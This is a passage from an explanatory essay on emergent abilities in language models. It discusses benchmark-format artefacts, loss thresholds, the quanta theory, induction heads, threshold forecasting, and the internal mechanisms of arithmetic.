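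The flat stretch is also hard to interpret, because small abilities are hard to detect on tests with few possible answers. A model that can judge 3 percent of ANLI's questions and guesses on the rest has an expected score of 35.3 percent, compared with 33.3 for one that always guesses. OpenAI's researchers estimated the random error on the third set at 1.2 points, so nobody could confidently tell the two models apart. A model that could do 3 percent of three-digit sums would get 60 right out of 2,000, which chance could hardly explain.

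The researchers suspected, more specifically, that GPT-3 was weak at some tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as the Word in Context test and judging whether one sentence paraphrases another. The difficulty might therefore lie partly in how the question is laid out. Merrill, Wu and colleagues' results support this, because they found some sensitivity to entailment from sentence probabilities alone in models from GPT-2 small upwards. Small models may have had some of the relevant information without being able to turn it into an answer. The comparison is rough, because Merrill and colleagues used different collections of sentences, and ANLI is harder by design.

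### Lettered answers

The layout of a test can create a jump without any sudden change in the underlying ability. One example is RACE-h, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school English exams, each with an article and four possible answers. Rae and colleagues listed the answers as (A) to (D) in the prompt and took the letter the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The models with 417 million, 1.4 billion and 7.1 billion parameters scored 27.2, 26.0 and 30.6 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Gopher scored 71.6 percent.

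The apparent sudden jump in reading comprehension between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters depended partly on showing the models the answer options. Rae and colleagues mention in a footnote that they also tried ending the prompt with the question and comparing the probabilities of the full answers as continuations, adjusted for how likely each answer was in general. Hiding the options this way raised the smaller models' scores and lowered Gopher's.

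OpenAI's researchers had scored GPT-3 on RACE-h in this second way and found no jump. With solved examples in the prompt, the three smallest models scored 34.3, 37.0 and 40.4 percent, and the largest scored 46.8. Even the smallest, with 125 million parameters, was well above chance, though it was less than a fiftieth of the size of the Gopher-family model that scored 30.6 percent.

Answering with a letter takes an extra step. The model has to decide which answer is right and then connect that answer to its letter. Suppose it prefers the right answer on a share $q$ of the questions and can connect an answer to its letter on a share $m$, guessing otherwise. Its score is

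$$A = mq+\frac{1-m}{4}$$

With some invented numbers, in which comprehension improves by the same amount each time:

| Prefers the right answer | Can connect it to a letter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0% | 25.0% |
| 40% | 5% | 25.8% |
| 45% | 20% | 29.0% |
| 50% | 95% | 48.8% |

The score leaps because the models learn to use letters, while their reading improves no faster than before.

Other tests in the Gopher paper fit this explanation. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, also uses lettered options but gives the model no article to read. On college biology, the same four models scored 27.1, 27.1, 27.1 and 70.8 percent. The three models with identical scores may well have chosen the same letter every time. The scores follow almost the same curve as on RACE-h, so the sharp rise there probably isn't specific to reading.

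TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often lead people into common mistakes, shows this more directly because Rae and colleagues tried several layouts. Guessing would score 22.6 percent.

| Parameters | Options hidden | Options listed | Options listed, ten solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 20.4% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| 7.1 billion | 21.5% | 23.0% | 22.9% |
| 280 billion | 25.3% | 29.5% | 43.7% |

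Going from 7.1 to 280 billion parameters adds 4 points in the first layout and 21 in the last, though every layout uses the same questions. The first column shows a slight rise, but a reader who saw only the last might describe truthfulness as an ability that emerged suddenly.

Gopher's 71.6 percent is still meaningful, because comparing the listed options and ruling some out is a useful skill in exams and elsewhere. Hiding the options prevents this, which may be why it lowered Gopher's score. This skill may also have appeared quite suddenly, but it differs from judging what a text supports, and a graph of RACE-h scores doesn't separate the two abilities.

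This problem affects FEVER less because its labels are words with a plain meaning, and the logistic regression corrects for a model's tendency to favour one label regardless of the claim. This may partly explain why much smaller models did well on FEVER than on RACE-h.

### Entailment over the course of training

Checkpoints from a single training run can fill some of the gaps between model sizes. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. They tested both models at intervals during training on five entailment datasets, with four solved examples in the prompt and lettered answer options.

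The larger model began to improve after about 250 billion tokens on ANLI and on αNLI, which tests whether a model can choose the more plausible explanation for a pair of observations. By 500 billion tokens it had overtaken a version of BERT trained on the tasks. This rise was fairly quick, taking an eighth of the run. The smaller model still scored at chance on three of the five collections when the run ended. Meta's finished model of the same size and design does better, so Madaan and colleagues conclude that models of this size improve late in pre-training. They describe the general pattern as steady development with some fluctuations.

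For the 8-billion-parameter model, they also measured how consistently its results improved from one checkpoint to the next, on a scale where 1 means improvement every time and 0 means no trend. On SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, accuracy scored 0.05 and the loss on the correct letter scored 0.38. On MNLI, which draws on many kinds of writing, the figures were 0.34 and 0.51. So the model gradually gave the correct letters better probabilities while its accuracy stayed at chance. It may have been getting better at judging entailment before its accuracy showed it, as GPT-3's middle-sized models probably did with subtraction. But the loss would also fall if the model only learned to spread its probability evenly over the permitted letters, which doesn't require judging entailment.

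Another of their measurements allows for degrees of support. For some of the sentence pairs, 100 people had each chosen a label, and they often disagreed. Madaan and colleagues compared the spread of these answers with the spread of the model's probabilities. The two grew steadily more alike during training, and among fully trained models, the larger ones were closer to people. Even the best models matched a group of people much less closely than two groups of people matched each other. A model could again do better on this measure just by becoming less overconfident. Of these measurements, though, this one comes closest to capturing how strongly a text supports a claim, and it improved without a jump.

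Without any solved examples in the prompt, all the finished models, including one with 405 billion parameters, did poorly on four of the five collections. A single example raised their scores a great deal, and going beyond about ten helped little. One example can't have taught a model what follows from what, so it must have shown the model what the question was asking. Models did reasonably well without examples on the fifth collection, αNLI, which comes closest to the reasoning in a detective novel. This may be because choosing between two stories is a more natural request than sorting sentence pairs into entailment, contradiction and neither.

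The timing also suggests that a model can have some sensitivity to entailment long before it can pass a test on it. In Merrill, Wu and colleagues' test, the sharp rise for Pythia-12b came after only about 1 billion tokens. The 70-billion-parameter model needed about 250 times as much text before it began to answer ANLI's lettered questions better. The models and the sentences differ, and ANLI is unusually hard, so the factor of 250 is only a rough indication. The early rise in Pythia-12b also shows that a fairly sudden change can happen at the very start of training. The usual comparisons of finished models would miss such a change, because even the smallest model would already be past it.

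*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) tracks a related ability, working out the order of several things from a set of clues. It reports that a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 0 percent up to step 10,000 of training, 24 percent at step 50,000 and 50 percent at the end, step 143,000. The improvement was therefore spread over most of the run. The puzzles are multiple-choice, so even guessing would score above 0 percent, and the model probably wasn't yet giving answers in the required form. If so, some of the rise came from learning the form.

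### Comparison with arithmetic

The case for an abrupt appearance is weaker for judging evidence than for arithmetic. GPT-3's score on two-digit addition rose by 44 points when the model doubled in size, and no simple trick explains the rise. No entailment result is as clear, because GPT-3's entailment scores rose by less, and between models that differ 13.5-fold in size. The rise on RACE-h is large, but it occurs between models that differ 40-fold in size, and it mostly disappears in GPT-3's results, where the researchers hid the answer options from the model.

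Addition also has the advantage that everyone agrees on the answers. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of the 405-billion-parameter model's mistakes on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one. In one example, the text says that the speaker had expected working on Liddy's campaign to be better than working on Bob's, and the question is whether the speaker expected to like Liddy's best. The official answer is that this doesn't follow, but the model and 66 of 100 people said it does. Because of disagreements like this, a score can level off while a model's judgement keeps improving.

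Performance on FEVER may still have changed suddenly among models with fewer than 1.4 billion parameters, and such a change would be the best support for Steinhardt's reading. It would have to come from something models that small could do with the evidence. Noticing that a sentence is about the wrong subject would be enough to raise a model's accuracy from 33 to 67 percent. To test whether a model also based its verdict on the content of the evidence, researchers would have to change that content and check whether the verdict changes too.

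## Can single abilities jump while the average loss falls smoothly?

Sums are so rare in ordinary text that a sudden jump in a model's ability to add would not visibly change its average loss. It is harder to find out whether abilities really develop this way, and whether a jump could be predicted. Model size is a poor predictor of ability, since a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a large one trained on little. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore compared test scores with pre-training loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

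### Test scores plotted against loss

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports on more than 30 models trained from scratch with the same design, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of these, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and the researchers tested them about every 43 billion tokens during training. Another 28 models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The twelve tests covered trivia, everyday reasoning, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and maths word problems. On the maths problems, which came from GSM8K and a Chinese translation of it, models had to write out their reasoning, but only the final answer counted.

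Models with the same loss scored about the same on each of the twelve tests regardless of size, even when one had 6 billion parameters and the other had 32 billion. This was not guaranteed, because two models could have reached the same average loss with quite different strengths. When the researchers plotted scores against computation instead, the curves for the three sizes differed on most tests.

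On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four, all the models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then their scores gradually climbed. These four were the two sets of word problems and two sets of exam questions, MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. Du and colleagues were surprised that the thresholds were so similar. The four tests are closer to two cases than four, since one set of word problems is a translation of the other and C-Eval resembles MMLU. Still, exam knowledge and word problems have little in common.

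On this evidence, the researchers proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. If chance level counts as zero, the score at loss $L$ is

$$S(L)=\begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L<\eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is the threshold and $f$ rises as the loss falls. If the loss falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, as $L_\infty+(N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, the ability appears at

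$$N=N_0\,(\eta-L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

A smooth loss curve and a sudden departure from chance are therefore compatible.

### Whether the thresholds depend on the scoring

To answer the objection that jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right option stayed flat and then rose at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to smooth away LaMDA's jumps, started to improve earlier.

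Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement is not progress on the task. For a question with four options, the Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. A model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 0 when A is right and 2 when it isn't, or 1.5 on average. A model that always gives each option a probability of one quarter scores 0.75, half as much, though neither model has learned anything about the questions. The models' Brier scores fell below 0.75 only after the loss passed the threshold.

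This is a good reply for exam questions. The researchers didn't do the same for GSM8K, where a model must get several steps right to earn any credit, so models could still be improving gradually at word problems where the curve is flat. GSM8K also tests more than arithmetic, because a model must first turn a story into a calculation.

Gopher's scores jumped on RACE, a collection of English exams, but in these experiments RACE scores improved smoothly, even though the prompts resembled those for MMLU. Du and colleagues suspect that MMLU has a threshold because its questions are difficult. If so, learning to answer in the required format can't fully explain why MMLU scores stayed flat before the threshold.

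### What a threshold leaves open

The figure of 2.2 nats applies to one corpus and one tokenizer. If another tokenizer split the same text into 20 percent more tokens, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss of 1.83 nats per token. Changing the corpus also changes the average, since some kinds of text are easier to predict than others.

A more serious limitation is that nobody knows where a threshold is until a model has crossed it. At a loss of 2.3, these models' GSM8K scores would have looked the same as scores on a task no language model could ever learn. Du and colleagues also warn that larger models may not have any new thresholds to cross. Their results support Steinhardt's decision to track loss instead of model size, but they don't show which ability will appear next or at what loss.

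It isn't obvious why the average loss should determine how well a model does on sums or exam questions, since it contains almost no information about them.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Michaud and colleagues have a theory that would solve the puzzle. They suppose that predicting text requires a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. Their theory makes three assumptions:

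1. A network has either learned a skill or not, with nothing in between.
2. Networks learn the skills in order of how much each one lowers the loss.
3. The frequencies with which text requires the skills follow a power law.

If every network learns the same skills in the same order, we can tell from a network's average loss how many skills it has learned, and therefore which ones. A threshold like Du and colleagues' would be the loss at which networks learn a particular skill.

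In the simplest version, each token requires just one skill, and the $k$th skill on the list is the one required with probability

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a token costs $b$ nats before the network learns the skill and $a$ nats afterwards, the average loss of a network with $n$ skills is approximately

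$$L_n\approx a+\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1, and that learning a skill lowers the loss on its tokens from 3 nats to 1. About 61 percent of tokens then require the first skill, 15 percent the second and 7 percent the third. Let the tenth skill, which 0.6 percent of tokens require, be addition:

| Skills learned | Average loss in nats | Loss on sums in nats |
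|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.78 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.22 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.13 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1 |

The loss on sums drops by two-thirds in a single step, while the average loss drops by about 1 percent. The part of the average that more learning could remove is 0.116 nats after the network has learned ten skills and 0.012 after a hundred, so learning ten times as many skills reduces it to about a tenth. This part follows a power law in the number of skills learned, even though the network learns each skill in a jump. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network ten times larger learns ten times as many skills, and the loss follows the same power law in model size.

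Real models improve much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size in the Pythia series. With that value of $\alpha$, only 8 percent of tokens would require the first skill, and halving the removable part of the loss would take more than 4,000 times as many skills. Single jumps in the average loss would be even harder to see than they are in the table.

To show that the mechanism works in a trained network, the researchers invented 500 small puzzles. In each one, the network receives a string of 100 ones and zeros and must determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. The positions differ from puzzle to puzzle, and a marker identifies the puzzle. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some appeared far more often than others. On any one puzzle, the loss stayed level for a while and then fell quickly. Networks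 learned the common puzzles first, and the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly.

### Does ordinary text divide into separate skills?

The puzzles satisfy the theory's assumptions because the researchers designed them to. For evidence from real text, they recorded the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million individual tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size, but more often it fell at several.

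The theory can explain this if most tokens draw on several skills, which networks acquire at different sizes. But then it can explain almost any curve, since a smooth curve could always be the sum of many small jumps. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, and that it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

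The researchers also tried to identify the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which of the smallest model's weights mattered for predicting them. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of places where a number continues a sequence. The group sizes fell off as a power law with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 predicted by the theory. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so this agreement is only weak support for the theory.

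Michaud and colleagues give "2534 + 7261 =" as an example of text that requires its own kind of computation. But addition could be several separate entries on the list, such as recognising that a total comes next, estimating its size, finding the last digit and carrying. A network's score on whole sums will rise quickly if it learns these skills close together, and slowly if they are far apart on the list. This would be consistent with both the slow improvement in GPT-3's arithmetic up to 6.7 billion parameters and the much faster improvement afterwards.

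The theory also suggests a way to use Steinhardt's rule to forecast when an ability will appear. Michaud and colleagues propose estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. If a network needed a million examples to learn addition, and one token in 100,000 provided one, it should learn addition after about 100 billion tokens. But nobody knows how many examples addition really takes, and harder procedures presumably take more, so frequency alone can't predict the order in which abilities appear.

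### A jump that shows in the total loss

The ability to continue repeated patterns is so widely useful that the average loss visibly changes when a model acquires it. Small language models do so early in training, when they form what *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) calls induction heads. An attention head is a component that lets a network draw on earlier tokens. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A now appears again, an induction head makes B more probable. This requires two attention heads in different layers. The first attaches to each token some information about the token before it. The second uses that information to find what followed A last time, and copies it.

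Induction heads lower a model's average loss even though they raise its loss on some tokens. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, for example, a model with induction heads is much better at completing the name "Dursley" once it has already appeared. But when "Mrs Potter" first appears, after two mentions of Mrs Dursley, the model does worse than it did before the heads formed, because it predicts "Dursley" again.

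Olsson and colleagues measured how much models benefit from context by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. Up to about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the loss on the later token was lower by less than 0.15 nats. By 5 billion tokens, the difference was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the total loss fell unusually fast, leaving a visible bump in the curve.

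Several experiments suggest that the heads caused the improvement. Models with only one layer can't form the circuit, and they showed neither the bump nor much benefit from context. When the researchers changed the design so that a single layer was enough, one-layer models gained the ability, and larger models gained it earlier. Removing the heads from small trained models eliminated much of the benefit from context. For large models, the only evidence is that the changes coincided, and the researchers had only 15 checkpoints to establish the timing.

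The bump is visible because repetition is common. If one token in 100,000 completed a sum, perfect arithmetic would lower the average loss per token by less than 1/3,000 of the 0.25-nat gain on late tokens. Olsson and colleagues make the same comparison and write that the emergence of arithmetic "would be microscopic on the loss curve".

Scaling laws for finished models don't show the bump, because large models pass it in the first 1 or 2 percent of training. A smooth curve across finished models therefore doesn't imply that each model learned smoothly.

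Induction heads fit Steinhardt's rule well, and Steinhardt counts in-context learning among its successes. In-context learning greatly lowers the loss, and it appeared in every model with enough layers to support it.

### Finding a threshold in advance

Loss thresholds would be more useful if researchers could find them before any model had crossed them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to do this by giving weak models extra training on the task in question. This fine-tuning made models rise above chance at a higher pre-training loss than few-shot prompts did, and more fine-tuning examples moved the threshold further. The researchers fitted the threshold $E$ to the number of examples $D$ with

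$$E(D)=k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha}+C$$

and then extended the curve down to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt.

Suppose models fine-tuned on 8,000 examples of a task rise above chance at a loss of 2.40, those fine-tuned on 1,000 examples at 2.30, and those fine-tuned on 125 at 2.19. These invented figures lie almost exactly on the curve with $\alpha=1$, $k=0.05$ and $C=1.95$. The curve gives a threshold of 2.03 for a prompt with five examples, and calculating this threshold doesn't require a model with a loss that low.

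For the real test, the researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an openly available model, with 3 billion parameters. They checked the forecasts against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks they tried, including GSM8K and MMLU, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then withheld the better checkpoints to find out how early they could have made a successful forecast:

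| Task | Computation at the threshold, relative to the best model needed for the forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly a threefold difference in model size, judging by another forecast from Snell and colleagues. This one was for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, of which LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16 percent. They predicted that models would begin to succeed at a loss 0.15 nats lower, which they translated into about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because no LLaMA 2 model was that large.

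The method also predicts only a short way ahead, to models trained with about four times the computation. PaLM succeeded on Word in Context with roughly eight times GPT-3's computation, so even at its best the method might not have predicted that success from GPT-3 alone. Snell and colleagues contrast their results with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which covered a 1,000-fold increase in computation but didn't start from models performing at chance.

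Another of their experiments shows that thresholds depend on the training text. The researchers compared the first OpenLLaMA series with a second that differed only in its training corpus, measuring the loss of both on the same held-out web pages. The second series rose above chance on MMLU at a higher loss, so a task has no single fixed threshold even when loss is measured on the same text. The fine-tuning method still correctly predicted which series would succeed first.

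Steinhardt's rule can suggest which abilities to look for, and fine-tuning can then estimate how far away one of them is, if somebody has written a test and a few hundred training examples for it. The researchers expect fine-tuning to work less well for abilities that combine many different skills.

### The same training, different abilities

Forecasting a threshold assumes that models trained the same way end up with the same abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested this on addition in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed within each size. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards and using hints that marked each digit's position. The test used 40-digit numbers.

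At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful networks and their average accuracy grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at one particular size.

A researcher who trains only one network of each size can easily mistake a gradual rise in the chance of success for a threshold. Suppose the chance is 30 percent at the smallest size, 50 percent at the next and 70 percent at the largest. In 49 percent of such experiments, the results will switch once from failure to success as size increases. In 30 percent, a larger network will fail where a smaller one succeeded.

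The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a measure that changes continuously, so exact match didn't create them. They also found a real threshold, but at a different network size from the jump in the typical result. No network with one layer could add the longer numbers, and successes first appeared suddenly in networks with three. Above that minimum, larger networks were more likely to succeed.

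The researchers then tested language models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with random weights, then continued training it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the text, nearly all the models scored about zero because they didn't give a valid option. At 10 percent, they split into one group near zero and another at or above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 did about as well as guessing or better. A model three times larger didn't split at 10 percent. Most of this jump came from answering in the right format, as with Gopher's lettered questions.

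The training losses of the 80 models formed a single smooth hump, while their losses on MMLU answers formed clearly separate clusters. Models with nearly the same training loss therefore differed in whether they could do the task at all, which appears to contradict Du and colleagues.

The two results may apply to different conditions. Zhao and colleagues' models were close to the limit of what their size or their data allowed, where small chance differences in training could matter most, while Du and colleagues' larger models had trained on trillions of varied tokens. But Du and colleagues trained only one long run at each size, so they could hardly have detected a split between runs of the same size. Replacing two layers is also only a substitute for training a large model 80 times from scratch, which is too expensive. For now, Steinhardt's rule is safer as the claim that lower loss makes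 an ability more likely, without guaranteeing it in any one model.

### Predicting scores from loss

Most attempts to predict test scores concern tasks on which models already do better than chance, and even these attempts often fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that only 18, or 39 percent, improved in the smooth way that forecasters assume. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, got worse with scale or rose suddenly.

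The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. On a set of questions about everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one project but improved steadily in another that offered a different number of answer choices. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of web pages reversed which of two training corpora seemed better for answering questions in conversation. Lourie and colleagues say their finding applies to current practice and might not hold with better methods.

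*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, is more favourable to loss as a predictor of ability. It relies on a result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if their design and tokenizer differ. This is compatible with the 39 percent. Two models with a loss of 2.0 may do equally well on a task, but a researcher who has only seen models with a loss of 2.3 may still be unable to predict how well.

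Some researchers dispute even this. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which models with nearly identical loss performed quite differently. Du and colleagues reply that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before testing them. They also argue that Liu and colleagues' theory covers only models close to the lowest loss they could reach, and that large language models are not that close.

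The average loss falls smoothly only if researchers tune the training settings carefully. For models of 4 to 34 million parameters, the 2026 paper found no scaling law when it tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and it needed 256 to find an accurate one. Larger models are less sensitive to these settings, but a forecaster who extrapolates from small, badly tuned models may get even the loss wrong.

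Several newer methods therefore use something other than the average loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) bypasses loss and reports that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests follows a simple power law in training computation, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a network that predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve fitted to the average loss. But both methods extrapolate from past scores, which are flat for a task on which every model still scores at chance.

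*SuperValid* (2026) measures the loss on text chosen to require the abilities in question. This loss also fell smoothly as models grew. Loss on text that restated the relevant knowledge in many different contexts predicted test scores better than loss on test questions with the right answers filled in. The same approach would suit arithmetic and evidence-weighing. To track evidence-weighing, a researcher would need passages whose conclusions depend on the evidence given earlier, varied enough that a model couldn't predict the conclusions from the wording alone.

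## Why does long multiplication lag, if it too would lower the loss?

Ordinary text contains products as well as sums. The pay on a payslip is hours times the hourly rate, and the floor area in a property listing is length times width. Guessing blindly at the eight digits of a product of two four-digit numbers adds 18.4 nats to a model's loss, more than the 6.9 nats for the theatre's three-digit total. Yet the largest GPT-3 got only 29 percent of two-digit products right, compared with 100 percent of two-digit sums, and later models have also multiplied less reliably than they add. Steinhardt's rule applies equally to both, so it can't explain the difference, which comes partly from what models learn when they learn to add.

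### From memorised sums to a general method

The second principle in Steinhardt's 2023 post is that simple heuristics tend to give way to more complex ones as models grow and train on more and better data. For a model that has seen few sums, the simplest heuristic that works is to memorise the answers. A procedure that works for any pair of numbers is harder to find, but it does better once there are too many pairs to memorise.

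Steinhardt had seen this happen in a very small network. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2023 paper he wrote with Nanda, Chan and colleagues, describes teaching clock arithmetic to a one-layer network. The numbers ran from 0 to 112 and started again from 0 at 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but nearly all the others wrong. Much later, without any new examples, it began to get the others right too. This delayed jump in accuracy is called grokking, and *Convergent Evolution* reports it for three-digit sums.

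When the researchers took the network apart, they found that it had learned to add angles. It places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$, and then uses a school identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network uses this and the matching identity for sines to find the answer $c$ that makes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ largest, which is the correct total. A single value of $w$ barely separates neighbouring answers, so the network uses several at once.

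This method developed gradually while the score on new sums stayed poor. The score jumped only in a late "clean-up" phase, when the network discarded its memorised answers. Steinhardt's post cites the clean-up as a case of a model changing its internal method without any change to the task.

The experiment illustrates his second principle well, but not his first. Once the network had memorised its training sums, its training loss was close to zero, so a better method could hardly lower it. The general method, adding angles, replaced memorisation because training also penalised large weights, and this method fits the same sums with smaller ones. In pre-training, by contrast, a language model mostly reads text it hasn't seen before. A memorised sum helps only when the same sum comes up again, whereas a general method also lowers the loss on new sums.

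### How language models add

Language models don't seem to move so cleanly from memory to a single general method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that several open models represent numbers on a kind of helix. Part of the representation grows steadily with the number, and the rest traces circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100, like the patterns in *Convergent Evolution*. Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that the models add by combining these circles, much as the clock-arithmetic network does.

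Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in 2024, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They examined individual neurons and found many partial rules, each of which responds to a pattern in the numbers and makes certain answers more likely. For the theatre's 347 + 285, one rule might raise the probability of answers from 600 to 650, and another might raise the probability of answers that end in 2. Only 602, 612, 622, 632 and 642 fit both rules. A third rule for answers from 625 to 640 would leave only 632, without any part of the model carrying a ten.

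These two accounts may be compatible, since the rules could take their information from the circles. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found something close to a combination of the two. One path through the network produces a rough total in the low nineties, and another uses the 6 and the 9 to produce only the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the textbook method of carrying the one, not the process they had traced.

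Such bundles of rules are unsurprising, since getting arithmetic partly right already lowers the loss. A model can learn the rules one at a time during training, and for short sums, the answer's approximate size and last digit are enough.

A model that adds with partial rules and remembered answers should do better on familiar numbers, and models do. In the earlier work by Razeghi and colleagues, accuracy on some tasks was more than 70 percentage points higher for problems with the most common numbers than for those with the rarest. Some of this gap may exist because common numbers tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to calculate with. But the accuracy of a model that had learned a general procedure should depend much less on which numbers it was given.

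Models may also use different parts of the network for longer numbers. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, on sums of two numbers with every combination of lengths from one to eight digits. To find which attention heads influenced the answer, they copied each head's activity from a run on one sum into a run on another. The important heads differed between sums of two equally long numbers, sums with one single-digit number, and all other sums. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and it was higher when the longer number came first.

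This is preliminary evidence from one model. Sun and colleagues compared only attention heads because they assumed that the network's other main components, its MLP layers, mostly store facts. Nikankin and colleagues found the rules for arithmetic in MLP layers, so the comparison may have missed much of the calculation.

The way a tokenizer splits numbers adds another difficulty. Suppose it cuts them into groups of three digits from the left:

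| Grouping | First number | Second number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 421, 530, 2 | 736, 048, 1 | 115, 757, 83 |
| From the right | 4, 215, 302 | 7, 360, 481 | 11, 575, 783 |

In the second row, each group of digits in the total is the sum of the corresponding groups in the two numbers. For example, 215 + 360 = 575. In the first row, the total has one more digit than the numbers being added, which shifts every group, so 530 + 048 has no simple relation to 757. *Tokenization counts* found that OpenAI's models added much better when commas forced them to group digits from the right. Without the commas, one model scored only 8 percent on problems whose total had an extra digit.

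### Why the middle digits are hard

A rough size and a last digit are not enough for a long product. Take 4,827 × 3,516 = 16,971,732. Long multiplication calculates each digit from a column of products of single digits, plus whatever the previous column carries over:

| Column | Products of single digits | Carried in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 12 + 7 | 4 | 23 | 3 |
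| Hundreds | 48 + 2 + 35 | 2 | 87 | 7 |
| Thousands | 24 + 8 + 10 + 21 | 8 | 71 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 4 + 40 + 6 | 7 | 57 | 7 |
| Hundred-thousands | 20 + 24 | 5 | 49 | 9 |
| Millions | 12 | 4 | 16 | 6 |
| Ten-millions | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In 4,827 × 3,516, the first two digits and the last digit of the answer are easy to find. The last digit needs only 7 × 6, and multiplying 4,800 by 3,500 gives 16.8 million, which is enough to get the first two digits right in this case. The thousands digit is harder because it requires four products from its own column and a carry that depends on six more. If a model leaves out one of those four products, 4 × 6, the column's total is 47 instead of 71 and the model writes 7 instead of 1. Getting most of a column right is little better than guessing, because only the last digit of the column's total appears in the answer.

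Addition rarely needs such long chains. The carry into a column is always 0 or 1, and nine times out of ten the digits in the column to its right determine which. When those digits add up to 9, the carry depends on the next column to the right. A model that uses only neighbouring columns will therefore add fairly well and can learn the exceptions later.

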